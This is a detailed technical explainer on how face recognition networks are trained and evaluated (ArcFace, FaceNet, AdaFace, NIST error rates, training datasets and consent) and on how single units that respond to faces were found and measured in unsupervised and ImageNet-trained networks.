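Training starts from ordinary classification, with each person in the training set as a class. A last layer on top of the template has one output per person. Output j has 512 weights of its own, W_j, and combines them with the template x into a score:

z_j = W_j · x + b_j

The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by dividing each e^(z_j) by the sum of these terms over all the people. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability for the right person. The rest of the training loop is the same as for a detector.

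A classifier can label every training photograph correctly and still produce poor templates. Suppose all templates lie on a circle, with person A's average direction at 0° and person B's at 60°. Two photographs of A have templates at 25° and −25°, and a photograph of B has one at 35°. Each template is closest to the right person's average, so the classifier makes no mistakes. But A's two templates are 50° apart, and the one at 25° is only 10° from B's. A gate that compared these templates directly would confuse the two people.

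Plain classification also lets the network lower its loss by making templates longer, which doesn't help at the gate because the gate uses only angles. Since W_j · x equals |W_j| |x| cos θ_j, where θ_j is the angle between the template x and the weights W_j for person j, a longer template raises the leading score further above the others. This makes the classifier more confident without changing any angle. ArcFace therefore drops the constants b_j and scales every W_j to length 1 and every template to a fixed length s, so the score for person j becomes s cos θ_j.

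The scale s is necessary because cosines cannot exceed 1. With 85,000 people and s = 1, even a perfect template, with a cosine of 1 for the right person and 0 for everybody else, would give the right person a probability of e/(e + 84,999), or about 0.00003, and a loss above 10. With s = 64, the usual setting, the probability is practically 1.

### The angular margin

ArcFace then makes the task artificially harder. During training it adds a margin m to the angle between a template and the weights for the right person, and leaves the other angles as they are:

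L = −ln [ e^(s cos(θ_y + m)) / ( e^(s cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ e^(s cos θ_j) ) ]

Here y is the right person and the sum runs over everyone else. Deng and colleagues set m to 0.5 radians, which is 28.6°.

Suppose a template has a cosine of 0.70 with the right person's weights and 0.30 with the closest rival's. The angle for the right person is arccos 0.70 = 0.795 radians. Adding 0.5 gives 1.295, which has a cosine of 0.27, so the right person now scores lower than the rival in the loss.

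With only these two people, the scores are 64 × 0.272 = 17.4 and 64 × 0.30 = 19.2. The right person's probability is 1/(1 + e^1.8), or 0.14, and the loss is 1.95. Without the margin, the scores would have been 44.8 and 19.2 and the loss about eight trillionths, so this photograph would have barely changed the weights. With the margin, training keeps adjusting the weights to separate the angles further. If the other person's cosine stays at 0.30, the loss falls to 0.69 when the right person's cosine reaches 0.72, and to 0.01 at 0.77.

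On the circle, a photograph of A now has to be 28.6° closer to A's direction than to B's. With the two directions 60° apart, each person's photographs are at most 15.7° from their average, so the nearest photographs of the two people are at least 28.6° apart. Two photographs of A can still be up to 31.4° apart, so the margin doesn't guarantee that every comparison will be correct.

Deng and colleagues compared several losses by training the same network with each one on CASIA, a small set of half a million photographs of about 10,000 people. The table shows the percentage of pairs of photographs that each version classified correctly. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) is an old standard test, CFP-FP pairs frontal views with profiles, and AgeDB-30 pairs pictures of people at different ages.

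| Training loss | LFW | CFP-FP | AgeDB-30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain classification | 99.08 | 94.39 | 92.33 |
| Fixed lengths, no margin | 98.56 | 89.79 | 88.72 |
| Triplet loss | 98.98 | 91.90 | 89.98 |
| CosFace | 99.51 | 95.44 | 94.56 |
| ArcFace | 99.53 | 95.56 | 95.15 |

Fixing the lengths alone made the templates worse, and they improved only when the margin was added. The form of the margin mattered much less. CosFace subtracts a constant from the cosine, while ArcFace adds one to the angle, and their results differ by at most 0.6 points. Margins between 0.4 and 0.55 also gave nearly the same results.

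The angles indicate that the margin helped mostly by pulling together photographs of the same person. On LFW, whose people were not in the training data, the average angle between a photograph and the centre of that person's templates fell from 34.0° without the margin to 28.1° with it. The average angle between one person's centre and the nearest other centre barely changed, from 65.6° to 66.6°.

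### Triplets before ArcFace

Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, the Google system, trained on comparisons from the start and used no classifier. Each training example is a triplet: an anchor photograph, another photograph of the same person, and one of somebody else. With templates of length 1, the loss for a triplet is

L = max(0, d²(anchor, same) − d²(anchor, other) + 0.2)

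where d² is the squared distance, which equals 2 − 2 cos θ. If the cosines are 0.70 for the same person and 0.65 for the other, the squared distances are 0.6 and 0.7, and the loss is 0.1. If the other person's cosine is 0.30, the loss is zero and the triplet has no effect on the weights.

Most triplets are useless in this way, so the choice of triplets determines how fast the network learns. Schroff and colleagues looked for hard ones within batches of about 1,800 faces. Always choosing the hardest could make the network collapse early in training and produce the same output for every image. They therefore preferred photographs of strangers that were further from the anchor than the matching photograph was, but by less than the margin. Training took 1,000 to 2,000 hours on a cluster of ordinary processors. Each template had 128 numbers.

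Deng and colleagues object that the number of possible triplets grows very rapidly with the size of the training set. ArcFace avoids searching through triplets by comparing each photograph with the weights for every person at once, so its last layer grows with the number of people.

### AdaFace and blurred photographs

It can be hard to recognise a face in a photograph because the person has turned away or grown a beard, or because the image is too blurred for anyone to recognise them. A network can still learn from the first kind of photograph. Kim, Jain and Liu (2022) point out in *AdaFace* that a network trained to identify people in the second kind will pick up other clues, such as clothing colour or image resolution.

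AdaFace makes the margin depend on image quality. For a measure of quality it uses the length of the template before scaling, which tends to be greater for clear pictures. The training program expresses this length relative to the average of recent batches, as a number q between −1 (short) and 1 (long). The right person's score is then

s (cos(θ_y − mq) − m(q + 1))

with m = 0.4. At q = −1, this is ArcFace with a slightly smaller margin, and at q = 0 it is CosFace. A cosine of 0.70 counts as 0.37 for a photograph with q = −1, as 0.30 at q = 0 and as only 0.12 at q = 1. The network must therefore do better on clear photographs than on blurred ones before the loss leaves it alone.

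The formula also changes which photographs affect the weights most. The gradient with respect to the right person's cosine has size s(1 − p) times a factor that depends on the angle. In ArcFace with a margin of 0.4, this factor is 1.30 at a cosine of 0.70 and 0.92 at a cosine of 0, so photographs that match the right person very poorly get less weight. AdaFace does the same for short templates. For long ones the order reverses, with a factor of 0.54 at a cosine of 0.70 and 0.92 at 0. The program treats q as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, since otherwise training could make the margin easier by shortening the templates.

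The change of loss made almost no difference on clear photographs. It helped more when the task was to match a face from surveillance video to the right person in a set of good portraits. After training on MS1MV2, AdaFace ranked the right person first in 65.3% of cases, compared with 57.4% for ArcFace. Switching to a newer training set, WebFace4M, helped more than changing the loss, raising ArcFace to 69.3% and AdaFace to 70.4%. When both pictures came from surveillance video, even the best version ranked the right person first only 35% of the time.

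### From training identities to strangers

The classifier layer is needed only for training. With 512 weights for each of 85,000 people, it contains 43.5 million weights, which would take up about 174 megabytes at four bytes each. The smaller of the two ArcFace networks takes up 160 megabytes without this layer. Its weights represent people in the training set, and the traveller at the gate is almost certainly not one of them. Deng and colleagues discard the layer after training and keep the part of the network that computes the template.

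Enrolling a new person then requires no training, so the network's weights don't change. The system computes a template from one photograph, stores it, and compares later photographs with it. If several photographs are available, Deng and colleagues average their templates. The memory of that particular face is therefore in the stored template, outside the network.

This works only if the directions that separate the people in the training data also separate strangers. Deng and colleagues tested this by removing from the training data anyone who appeared in the test sets, and Schroff and colleagues set aside about a million photographs of people the network had never seen. Accuracy depends heavily on the number of people in the training data. On a test with 1.58 million stored photographs, ArcFace identified 26.6% of the faces after training on CASIA and 81.0% after training on MS1MV2, at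 the same false positive rate.

The template space must also be large enough to keep many people apart. Deng and colleagues give a formula for the expected angle between nearest neighbours when people's centres lie at random on a sphere. In 512 dimensions, the formula implies that going from 10,000 people to 100 million would shrink this angle by only about 3.5%. Real faces are not distributed at random, though, and twins' templates will lie close together in any number of dimensions.

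### Where the training faces come from

Google trained FaceNet on 100 to 200 million private photographs of about 8 million people. Balaban complained in 2015 that the largest sets were all private. The largest public set in his survey had under half a million images. Public sets have since grown a lot, mostly with photographs of celebrities from the web.

MS1MV2 contains 5.8 million photographs of 85,000 people. Deng and colleagues made it by cleaning up MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection with many wrong labels. They used both software and annotators, who worked on faces from ethnic groups they knew well. Microsoft later withdrew MS-Celeb-1M. Kim and colleagues used MS1MV2 only to allow a fair comparison with earlier work, and urged others to move to newer data.

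Among the newer datasets, WebFace42M has about 42 million face images from the web, and its subset WebFace4M has 4.2 million. Glint360K covers about 360,000 people, and *SCOUT* (2026) used roughly 17 million templates from it. Two of the four networks in *SCOUT* were still trained on the older MS1MV2.

Wrong labels can distort tests as well as training. On the MegaFace test, ArcFace at first identified 81.0% of faces among a million distractors. After Deng and colleagues checked the test by hand and corrected many labels, the same network identified 98.4%, so nearly all of its apparent mistakes had come from wrong labels.

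Consent is a separate problem. Kim and colleagues assume that most face recognition sets never went through the ethical review normally required for research on people, and they would like to see large sets collected with informed consent. Another option is to train on synthetic faces. *SCOUT* mentions HyperFace, which treats the design of a training set as a packing problem. It places many invented identities far apart on the sphere of templates, then generates photographs of each. Other methods, such as ID-Booth, use image generators to produce varied pictures of a consistent identity. But the generators themselves usually learn from real photographs, so synthetic sets reduce the dependence on real people's pictures without ending it.

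### Error rates in NIST's tests

A border agency can't learn much from accuracy on LFW, because the best published figures are above 99.8% and measuring an FMR of one in a million takes many millions of different-person pairs. NIST runs the main independent test, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, on algorithms that developers submit. According to NIST, the evaluation runs continuously, and each participant can submit a new entry every four months.

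ROC (2025), an American vendor, explains two of the one-to-one tests. "Visa-border" compares a photograph from a visa application with a live picture taken at the border, and "border-border" compares a live picture with an earlier one. Both tests measure the FNMR at a threshold that gives an FMR of one in a million.

Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that Iris ID's algorithm placed 112th on the border-border test in a 2026 round with more than 350 algorithms. Its FNMR was 1.08%, which means it would turn away about one genuine traveller in 93. The best border result in NIST's March 2023 report was already 0.32% at the same FMR, according to Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:1 Verification*, so the leaders in 2026 are probably at a few tenths of a per cent or less. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) claims to have cut its visa-border errors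 by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

For searches, the corresponding measures are how often the system misses a person who is in the database and how often it returns a match for someone who isn't. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that NEC's system missed 0.15% when one search in a thousand gave a false positive. IDEMIA says it came first in 2026 in a search of mugshots of 12 million people.

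All these rates depend on the photographs and people tested. NIST also reports how false matches and misses vary with sex and region of birth. In its 2019 study, it applied one threshold to every group, chosen from a separate set of mugshots where it gave an FMR of 0.00003. A gate also uses one threshold for everybody, and its FMR can still differ between groups.

### Why training calls for no "face present" unit

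Every label in recognition training is a person's identity. There is no class for "no face", so the softmax divides all the probability among the people in the training set. If the detector wrongly marks a coffee pot as a face, the recognition network will compute 512 numbers for that crop, as it does for any other.

Some training crops contain no usable face because of blur or a bad detection. They are still labeled with a person's name, so the loss trains the network to assign them to that person and never to treat them as something other than a face.

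A face-present signal in the template would make people somewhat harder to tell apart. For example, suppose every template has length 1, two strangers' templates have a cosine of 0, and those from two photographs of one person have a cosine of 0.70. Adding one more number to every template, equal to 1 whenever there is a face, would raise the strangers' cosine to (0 + 1)/2 = 0.50 and the matching pair's to (0.70 + 1)/2 = 0.85. The gap between them would shrink from 0.70 to 0.35, and the margin in the loss works against this shrinkage.

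ArcFace's last step, batch normalisation, also tends to remove such a signal. During training, it subtracts from each of the 512 numbers that number's average over the current batch of images, so a number that was the same for every face would become zero. The step can then add a learned constant, but that constant is the same for every image, with or without a face.

A hidden unit may still happen to separate faces from other things. For example, it may respond to eyes because eye shape helps to tell people apart, and it would then respond to most faces and few chairs. But recognition training has no hard negatives such as clocks or balls, so it doesn't specifically reduce the unit's response to them. The unit's false alarm rate on clocks is therefore a side effect of what else it learned, and only a test on clocks can measure it.

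The length of the template may be a better place to look for a face signal. Kim and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.52 between this length and a standard image quality score on 1,534 training images. Clearer faces therefore tended to have longer templates, although the score accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in length. An image with no face might give a very short template, but their sample consisted of face images, so the result doesn't show whether it would. The length also combines all 512 numbers in the template, so it isn't a single-unit signal, and cosine similarity discards it when comparing templates.

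## A face unit learned from unlabelled video frames

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2012), Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Google and Stanford trained a very large network on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos and found a unit that responded more to faces than to other images. They were inspired by "grandmother neurons", hypothetical brain cells that each respond to one kind of object or even one person, and wanted to know whether such a cell could arise without supervision. If so, they argued, a baby could in principle learn to group faces together just by seeing many of them.

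### A billion weights and no labels

The training set was one 200 × 200 pixel colour frame from each of 10 million videos. To estimate how common faces were, Le and colleagues ran a ready-made face detector on 100,000 random 60 × 60 pixel patches. It detected a face in fewer than 3% of them.

The network has nine layers, which form three identical stages. Each stage has three steps:

1. Each filtering unit computes a weighted sum over an 18 × 18 patch of its input.
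2. Each pooling unit squares the filter outputs in a 5 × 5 neighbourhood, adds them up and takes the square root.
3. A normalisation step subtracts the average activity nearby and divides by its strength.

Each filter covers a small patch, as in a convolutional network, but every position has its own weights, which is why the network has about a billion weights. Only the filtering weights change during training. One copy of the network ran across 169 machines, and five copies trained in parallel on different parts of the data. Training ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines for three days according to the paper, or a week according to Le's slides for the conference talk.

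The network is a sparse autoencoder, which means that it learns to reproduce its own input while keeping most of its units quiet. (Here it is the network under study, not a second network that re-describes another's activations.) For one input x, each stage has the loss

L = |W₂W₁ᵀx − x|² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

W₁ᵀx is the list of filter outputs, and W₂ maps it to an approximation of the input, so the first term is the reconstruction error. In the second term, Hⱼ selects the filters in pool j, ε is a constant, and the square root is the pool's activation. λ, which was 0.1, weights the penalty on pool activations relative to the reconstruction error. Training minimised the sum of the three stages' losses.

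Suppose there are four filters in two pools, and ignore ε. If the filter outputs are 3 and 4 in the first pool and 0 and 0 in the second, the pool activations are 5 and 0, and the penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If the 3 and the 4 are in different pools, the penalty is 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7, although the filters are just as active. The penalty is therefore lower when filters that are often active together share a pool. A pool can then respond to several variants of a pattern, such as an edge in slightly different positions.

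In the formula as printed, halving all the weights in W₁ and doubling those in W₂ lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, repeated the experiment with a version that closes this loophole by fixing the length of every filter at 1 and using the same filters to encode and decode.

No term in the loss is specific to faces. If a face unit forms, it is presumably because faces are common in the videos and a unit for a common pattern lowers the reconstruction loss.

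### The search for the best unit

Le and colleagues did need labels to look for a face unit. They tested each unit on 37,000 images, made up of 13,026 faces from the LFW recognition test and 23,974 distractors from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects. For each unit, they tried 20 equally spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activations on these images and kept the most accurate one. They then reported the best unit.

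| Read-out | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Always "no face" | 64.8 |
| Best unit of the same network before training | 67.0 |
| Best unit of a one-layer network | 71.0 |
| Best unit after training without face images | 72.5 |
| Best of 100,000 linear filters | 74.0 |
| Best unit without the normalisation layers | 78.5 |
| Best unit of the full network | 81.7 |

Each linear filter was a random patch from the training images, and its activation was its cosine similarity to the test image. Up to 3% of random patches contained a face, so the best filter may well have been a picture of one. If so, the unit did 7.7 points better than a good face template.

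An accuracy of 81.7% means about 6,800 mistakes, just over half the 13,026 made by always answering "no face". Le and colleagues call the unit a face detector but don't report how many mistakes were missed faces and how many were false alarms. If its error rate was the same on both kinds of image, it missed about 2,400 faces and fired on about 4,400 distractors, which gives a precision of 71%. If only one window in 10,000 contained a face and the error rate stayed the same, only about one firing in 2,200 would be correct.

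### Choosing the winner on the test images

Training had fixed the network's weights before Le and colleagues tested it on what they describe as a hold-out set. But they also used these test images to choose which unit to report and where to put its threshold, so the unit's accuracy on them is too high. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping".

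Selecting the best of many units can inflate its measured accuracy. Suppose 1,000 units classify 100 images at random, and half the images show faces. A typical unit would get about 50 right, but the best would get about 66. Reporting only that unit would make it look like a face detector with 66% accuracy, although its expected accuracy on new images would be 50%. Choosing the unit and threshold on one half of the images and measuring accuracy on the other half avoids this error.

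Picking the best unit inflates its accuracy less when there are more test images. With 37,000 images instead of 100, the luckiest of the 1,000 guessers would reach only 50.8%. For a unit with a true accuracy near 81.7%, chance shifts the measured accuracy by about 0.2 points either way. Even if Le and colleagues had picked the best of a million equally good units, with 20 thresholds each, luck would have added little more than one point. The choice of unit did inflate the result, but it cannot explain the 7.7-point lead over the best filter, which was itself picked from 100,000 for its accuracy on the same images.

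### Faces from one collection and distractors from another

The faces and the distractors come from different datasets, which is a more serious problem. Photographs in LFW may differ from those in ImageNet in framing, sharpness, colour or compression, and a unit sensitive to any of these would score well without responding to faces as such. Picking the best of many units favours units that respond to such differences. Splitting the test set in half wouldn't reveal the problem, since both halves would contain the same differences.

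Image collections are surprisingly easy to tell apart. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports that a modern network could tell which of three large collections an image came from with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. That network was trained for the task, whereas no unit in the 2012 network was. But *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) reports that Torralba and Efros, who introduced the test in 2011, could distinguish collections with simple classifiers that used only basic image descriptors.

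Two of the 2012 results suggest that the unit did more than tell LFW from ImageNet. In one, Le and colleagues removed every training image in which the ready-made detector found a face, then retrained the network. The best unit's accuracy fell by 9.2 points to 72.5%, whereas a unit that relied on sharpness or compression should have kept its accuracy. The removed images also contained bodies, clothes and living rooms, so the loss of faces may not explain the whole drop. The new accuracy was still well above the 64.8% that always answering "no face" would score, which could reflect differences between the collections, faces that the detector overlooked, or both.

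Le and colleagues also searched the same network for a human-body unit, using positive and negative examples from a single benchmark. The best unit reached 76.7%, against 68.1% for the best linear filter, so at least one unit beat the filters when both sets of images came from the same source. The test for cat faces (74.8%) again took its distractors from ImageNet.

Some of the 6,800 mistakes may have been correct responses to real faces. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) found many incidental people in the part of ImageNet used for its recognition contest. If Le and colleagues' distractors included such images, any response to a real face in the background was counted as a mistake.

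### Pictures of what the unit prefers

Le and colleagues also used two kinds of picture to check that the unit's preferred input was a face. They displayed the 48 test images that activated it most, and they computed an artificial image that activated it even more and looked like a blurred face. The computation resembles training, but the program keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. After each step it rescales the image to a fixed overall strength, since otherwise it could raise the activation just by increasing the contrast.

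The 48 images are about 0.1% of the test set and, as with the Monarch unit in AlexNet, we can learn little from them about the faces below the threshold. Le and colleagues warn that top images can reflect noise and that the optimisation can get stuck on an image that is better only than similar ones.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, raised a deeper objection to using top images to interpret units. They found the images that gave the highest values for random weighted sums of all the units in a layer. These images had as much in common as the top images of single units, both in a network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet. For example, the top images for one random sum in the digit network shared a loop at the lower left. Similar top images are therefore weak evidence that a unit is dedicated to a particular thing.

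Szegedy and colleagues judged the similarity by eye, and they didn't run this comparison on the YouTube network. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites earlier work in which single units did match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions. It is still unclear whether the 2012 face unit detects faces more accurately than random sums of units in the same layer, because nobody seems to have compared them.

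### Shifted, resized and turned faces

A useful face signal should persist when a face changes position, size or viewpoint. To test the unit, Le and colleagues shifted and resized ten face images and plotted its average response. For rotation, they used ten sequences of photographs, each showing one head as it turned. The plots in Le's slides cover shifts of up to 20 pixels, sizes from 0.4 to 1.6 times the original, and turns of up to 90 degrees. Le and colleagues concluded that the unit was robust to all three changes.

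Tolerance to small shifts is partly built in, since every stage pools over neighbouring positions. Tolerance to turning is more impressive because no step in the design provides it. But the tests used only ten faces, which is very few, and an average can stay high while several of them fall below the threshold. The tests also included no distractors, and a unit that responded to any pale oval would give equally steady curves.

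This network's features were also fragile in a way these tests could not reveal. Szegedy and colleagues trained a car classifier on its top layer, then computed changes, too small to notice easily, that made the classifier miss cars in photographs. They did not try this on the face unit.

### Whether the network used the unit

Le and colleagues did not report switching the face unit off, so there is no direct evidence that the rest of the network depended on it. They did show that the network's weights as a whole were useful. They added a classifier for 22,000 ImageNet categories and trained the whole network further with labels. Accuracy was 15.8%, compared with 13.6% for the same network without the unsupervised training and 9.3% for the best earlier method. The unlabelled images contributed 2.2 points of the 6.5-point improvement. The face unit may have had no part in this, and the further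 training could have changed it completely.

### Repetitions, and the need for labels since 2012

Two other experiments found face units in networks trained on unlabelled YouTube images. Coates, Huval and colleagues trained a network with 1.8 billion weights on three machines full of graphics processors. Its best unit reached 88.2% on a similar test, after they weighted the images to match the 2012 proportions. In a network with 11 billion weights, the best unit reached 86.5%, so size alone didn't produce a cleaner face unit. They again used the labelled images to choose the unit, with faces from LFW and distractors from ImageNet.

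Coates, Karpathy and Ng, in *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, obtained face features without the large autoencoder, using a much simpler method. They cut 57 million 32 × 32 pixel patches from random positions in video thumbnails and clustered them by similarity, first using small parts of each patch and then combinations of parts. They estimated that well under 0.1% of the patches held a well-framed face. The best of the 150,000 resulting features had an area under the precision-recall curve of 86%, compared with 77% for a linear classifier trained on labelled faces. Because the patch positions were random, the face features cannot have resulted from photographers' habit of centring faces in the frame.

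The network of 1.15 billion weights is now of historical interest, but training without labels has become a common way to prepare vision networks. In self-supervised learning, a common form of this, the program makes its own targets from the data, for example by treating two crops of one photograph as a matching pair. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports many units with a recognisable meaning in both supervised and unsupervised networks. That fits the 2012 finding that such units can form without labels, but it doesn't show how well any of them would detect faces.

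Face recognition networks can learn from video without name labels. Datta, Sharma and Jawahar (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning of Face Representations*, assumed that a face tracked from frame to frame belongs to one person and that two faces in the same frame belong to different people. This gave them millions of training pairs from hundreds of videos without manual labelling. On low-resolution images, their network was more accurate than VGG-Face, a network trained on named photographs. A detector still has to find the faces in the frames first, and it is usually trained on labelled examples.

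## A face unit in AlexNet and the ways of measuring selectivity

AlexNet's 1,000 training categories do not include faces, but in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) found that a network almost identical to AlexNet has a channel that responds to them. They had written a program that displays every activation while the network processes live webcam video, so they could move around or hold things up to the camera and see which channels responded.

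### Channel 151

Channel 151 is in the fifth convolutional layer, where each channel has a 13 × 13 map of activations. It responded to human faces and kept responding when their size, pose, lighting or surroundings changed. It also responded to a cat's face and to lions' faces in a photograph. (The number 151 means something only in this one trained network. In a copy that started from other random weights, a similar channel could have any number.)

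Many ImageNet photographs contain faces, and Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the network learned to detect them because a face gives partial information about the photograph's category. For instance, a face might make "bow tie" more likely and "coral reef" less likely.

A network with the same design, trained to sort photographs into 205 kinds of place, provides some support for this idea. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) counted how many channels in the network's last convolutional stage seemed to stand for each kind of object. The counts correlated more strongly with the number of scene categories for which an object was the most useful clue (0.84) than with how often the object appeared in scenes (0.54). Nobody has made the same comparison for faces in AlexNet.

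Yosinski and colleagues didn't measure how often channel 151 fires on faces or other things, but its responses to the cat and the lions at least rule out "human face" as an accurate label. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs show a human face and 200 others show an animal's face, and that the channel fires on 90% of both groups and on nothing else. Its precision is then 33% as a detector of human faces and 100% as a detector of faces of any kind. Because ImageNet contains so many animals, the broader label may well describe what the channel learned.

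### What the pictures of a channel can miss

Yosinski and colleagues also looked at the nine image patches from the training set that activated each channel most. For channel 151, all nine showed human faces. Someone who had seen only these patches would have called it a human face detector and missed its responses to the cat and the lions.

Channel 2 in the same layer shows more clearly that a channel's top patches can miss some of what it responds to. Its top nine patches showed dog faces, but on the live display it also responded to flowers on a blanket.

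The artificial image that Le and colleagues computed for their face unit came from activation maximisation, which needs no photographs. In the version that Yosinski and colleagues used, each step changes an image x to raise an activation a:

x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

Here ∂a/∂x is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and η is the step size. The function r then makes the image a little more natural.

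The invented unit with an eye strip and a cheek strip shows why r is necessary. Its weights are −2 and +2, so every step darkens the eye strip and brightens the cheek strip. The process ends with the unit's preferred input, pure black above pure white, which doesn't look like a face but produces an activation of 1.5, five times that of the example face.

In a deep network, the same process without r tends to produce extreme pixel values and fine repetitive patterns. To counter this, Yosinski and colleagues shrank all pixel values slightly, blurred the image, and reset pixels to the average training colour if they had small values or contributed little to the activation. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and picked four that gave recognisable pictures in different styles. The published images are clear partly because they chose these settings and picked good examples by hand.

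Starting from several random images can produce several pictures for the same channel. For channel 2, these pictures partly showed the flowers missing from the top nine patches. But each run still optimizes for high activation, so it can miss things that activate the channel only moderately. The pictures also don't show how often the channel fires on ordinary photographs.

Gale and colleagues tested whether people can name what such images show. They made 100 images for each of 3,299 AlexNet units and channels, using a newer method in which an image generator keeps the results realistic. Five or six volunteers looked at each set and said whether its images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the viewers said yes for 59.3% of the output units, but for only 4.3% of the channels in the fifth layer (about 11 of 256).

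Even agreement among viewers was a poor guide to what a hidden channel responded to. When viewers agreed on an object for a channel in the fifth layer, it matched the category of the channel's most activating photograph in only 34% of cases. All the viewers of one channel's images said they saw dogs. The channel's top photograph was of a retriever, but the category with the highest average activation was "monitor". The instructions asked about whole objects, animals and places, so it isn't clear how viewers would have answered for a set of faces.

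### Precision, mean selectivity and localist selectivity

Zhou and colleagues used top images to estimate how large an area each channel responds to. For each channel, they took the images with the highest activations from a set of about 200,000. They covered part of each image with a small patch, at about 5,000 positions in turn, and recorded how much the activation changed. In the last stage of the ImageNet network, the area was about 70 pixels wide on average, although the connections cover a width of 195 pixels.

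They then cut out the relevant regions of the top 60 images and showed them to paid workers online. The workers named the common theme and marked the images that didn't fit it. The channel's precision was the share of images that did fit. About 60% of the channels in each layer scored above 75%, the threshold Zhou and colleagues used for a clear theme. In the network trained on places, nine channels seemed to detect people, each at a particular size or doing a particular activity.

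This measure is precision with the threshold set just below the 60th image, so a unit can score high and still have a very low hit rate, as the Monarch unit did. The workers also chose the label after seeing the images, which makes the label more likely to fit them.

Class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS), which Gale and colleagues take from earlier work by Morcos and co-workers, uses every image instead:

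CCMAS = (μ_A − μ_other) / (μ_A + μ_other)

Here μ_A is the average activation for category A and μ_other is the average for all other images. If activations cannot be negative, the score is 0 when the averages are equal and 1 when the unit responds only to images in A. A score of 0.9 means μ_A is 19 times μ_other.

Localist selectivity is the stricter standard, and the unit for "j" in a recurrent network met it. To be localist, a unit must respond more strongly to every image in category A than to any image outside it. The hit rate at perfect precision is a graded version of this standard. It is the share of images in A that exceed a threshold set just above the unit's strongest response to an image outside A. For a localist unit, this share is 100%.

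### One unit, several verdicts

A hypothetical image set contains 10 faces and 90 other images. A unit's activation is 10 for four of the faces and 0 for the other six. It is 5 for nine of the other images and 0 for the remaining 81.

The average is 40/10 = 4 for the faces and 45/90 = 0.5 for the rest, so the CCMAS is 3.5/4.5 = 0.78. The top four images are all faces, so their precision is 100%. Both results make the unit look like a face detector.

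The ROC area is calculated by comparing every face with every non-face image, counting one point when the face activates the unit more and half a point for a tie. The four faces at 10 exceed all 90 non-faces, which gives 360 points. The six faces at 0 tie with 81 non-faces and fall below the other nine, which gives 40.5 points each, or 243 in total. The area is therefore 603/900 = 0.67, not far above the 0.5 of a useless unit. A threshold between 5 and 10 excludes every false alarm but misses 60% of the faces. The unit is also not localist, because nine non-faces activate it more than six of the faces do.

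The table compares it with two units based on examples that Gale and colleagues constructed. Unit B gives 10 for one face and 0 for everything else. Unit C gives 0.9 for every face and 0.8 for every other image.

| Unit | CCMAS | ROC area | Hit rate without false alarms | Localist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (the example above) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 40% | No |
| B (one face only) | 1.00 | 0.55 | 10% | No |
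| C (small, reliable difference) | 0.06 | 1.00 | 100% | Yes |

CCMAS ranks these units in exactly the wrong order for someone who wants to detect faces with a threshold. It depends only on averages, and one strong response can produce the same average as many weak ones. When a unit gives 0 for most images, a few responses can produce a very high score.

Oikarinen and colleagues propose two sanity checks for measures of selectivity, the Missing Labels Test and the Extra Labels Test. They report that ROC area, difference in average activation, and precision among the top inputs each fail at least one test and can't be relied on alone.

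Unit A illustrates the problem with missing labels. Suppose someone mislabels half the faces as non-faces, two that give 10 and three that give 0. The ROC area falls only from 0.67 to 0.66 and the CCMAS only from 0.78 to 0.71, but the precision at a threshold between 5 and 10 drops from 100% to 50%, which reveals the mistake.

### Comparing activation maps with labelled regions

The measures above treat each image as a whole. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, also asked where in the image a channel responds. They assembled a collection called Broden, in which people had outlined many kinds of objects, parts and materials, while other labels covered colours, textures and scenes. Their procedure has four steps:

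1. Run every image through the network and collect the channel's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of all map positions exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the area above the threshold.
4. For each concept, calculate the intersection over union (IoU) of the marked and labelled regions, with the areas summed over the relevant images.

Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04, a much lower threshold than the one used for matching boxes in face detection. Suppose a channel marks 500 pixels and faces also cover 500. If 39 pixels are in both regions, the union is 961 and the IoU is 0.041, so the channel counts as a face detector although 92% of its marked area lies elsewhere. In an image area of 100,000 pixels, chance alone would give an overlap of two or three pixels, so the channel does carry information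 about faces, but "detector" overstates how well it picks them out.

The fixed 0.5% can also limit scores. If faces cover 5% of the total area, a channel whose marked pixels all lie on faces gets an IoU of only 0.10. The cut-off is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much area a concept covers. Bau and colleagues say that their comparisons between networks don't depend on the exact value.

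A channel can only be matched to concepts that are in the labeled collection. Bau and colleagues give one channel of an AlexNet trained on places the label "heads". If a channel responded to faces but not to the backs of heads, a collection with labels for heads but not faces could not be used to detect the difference.

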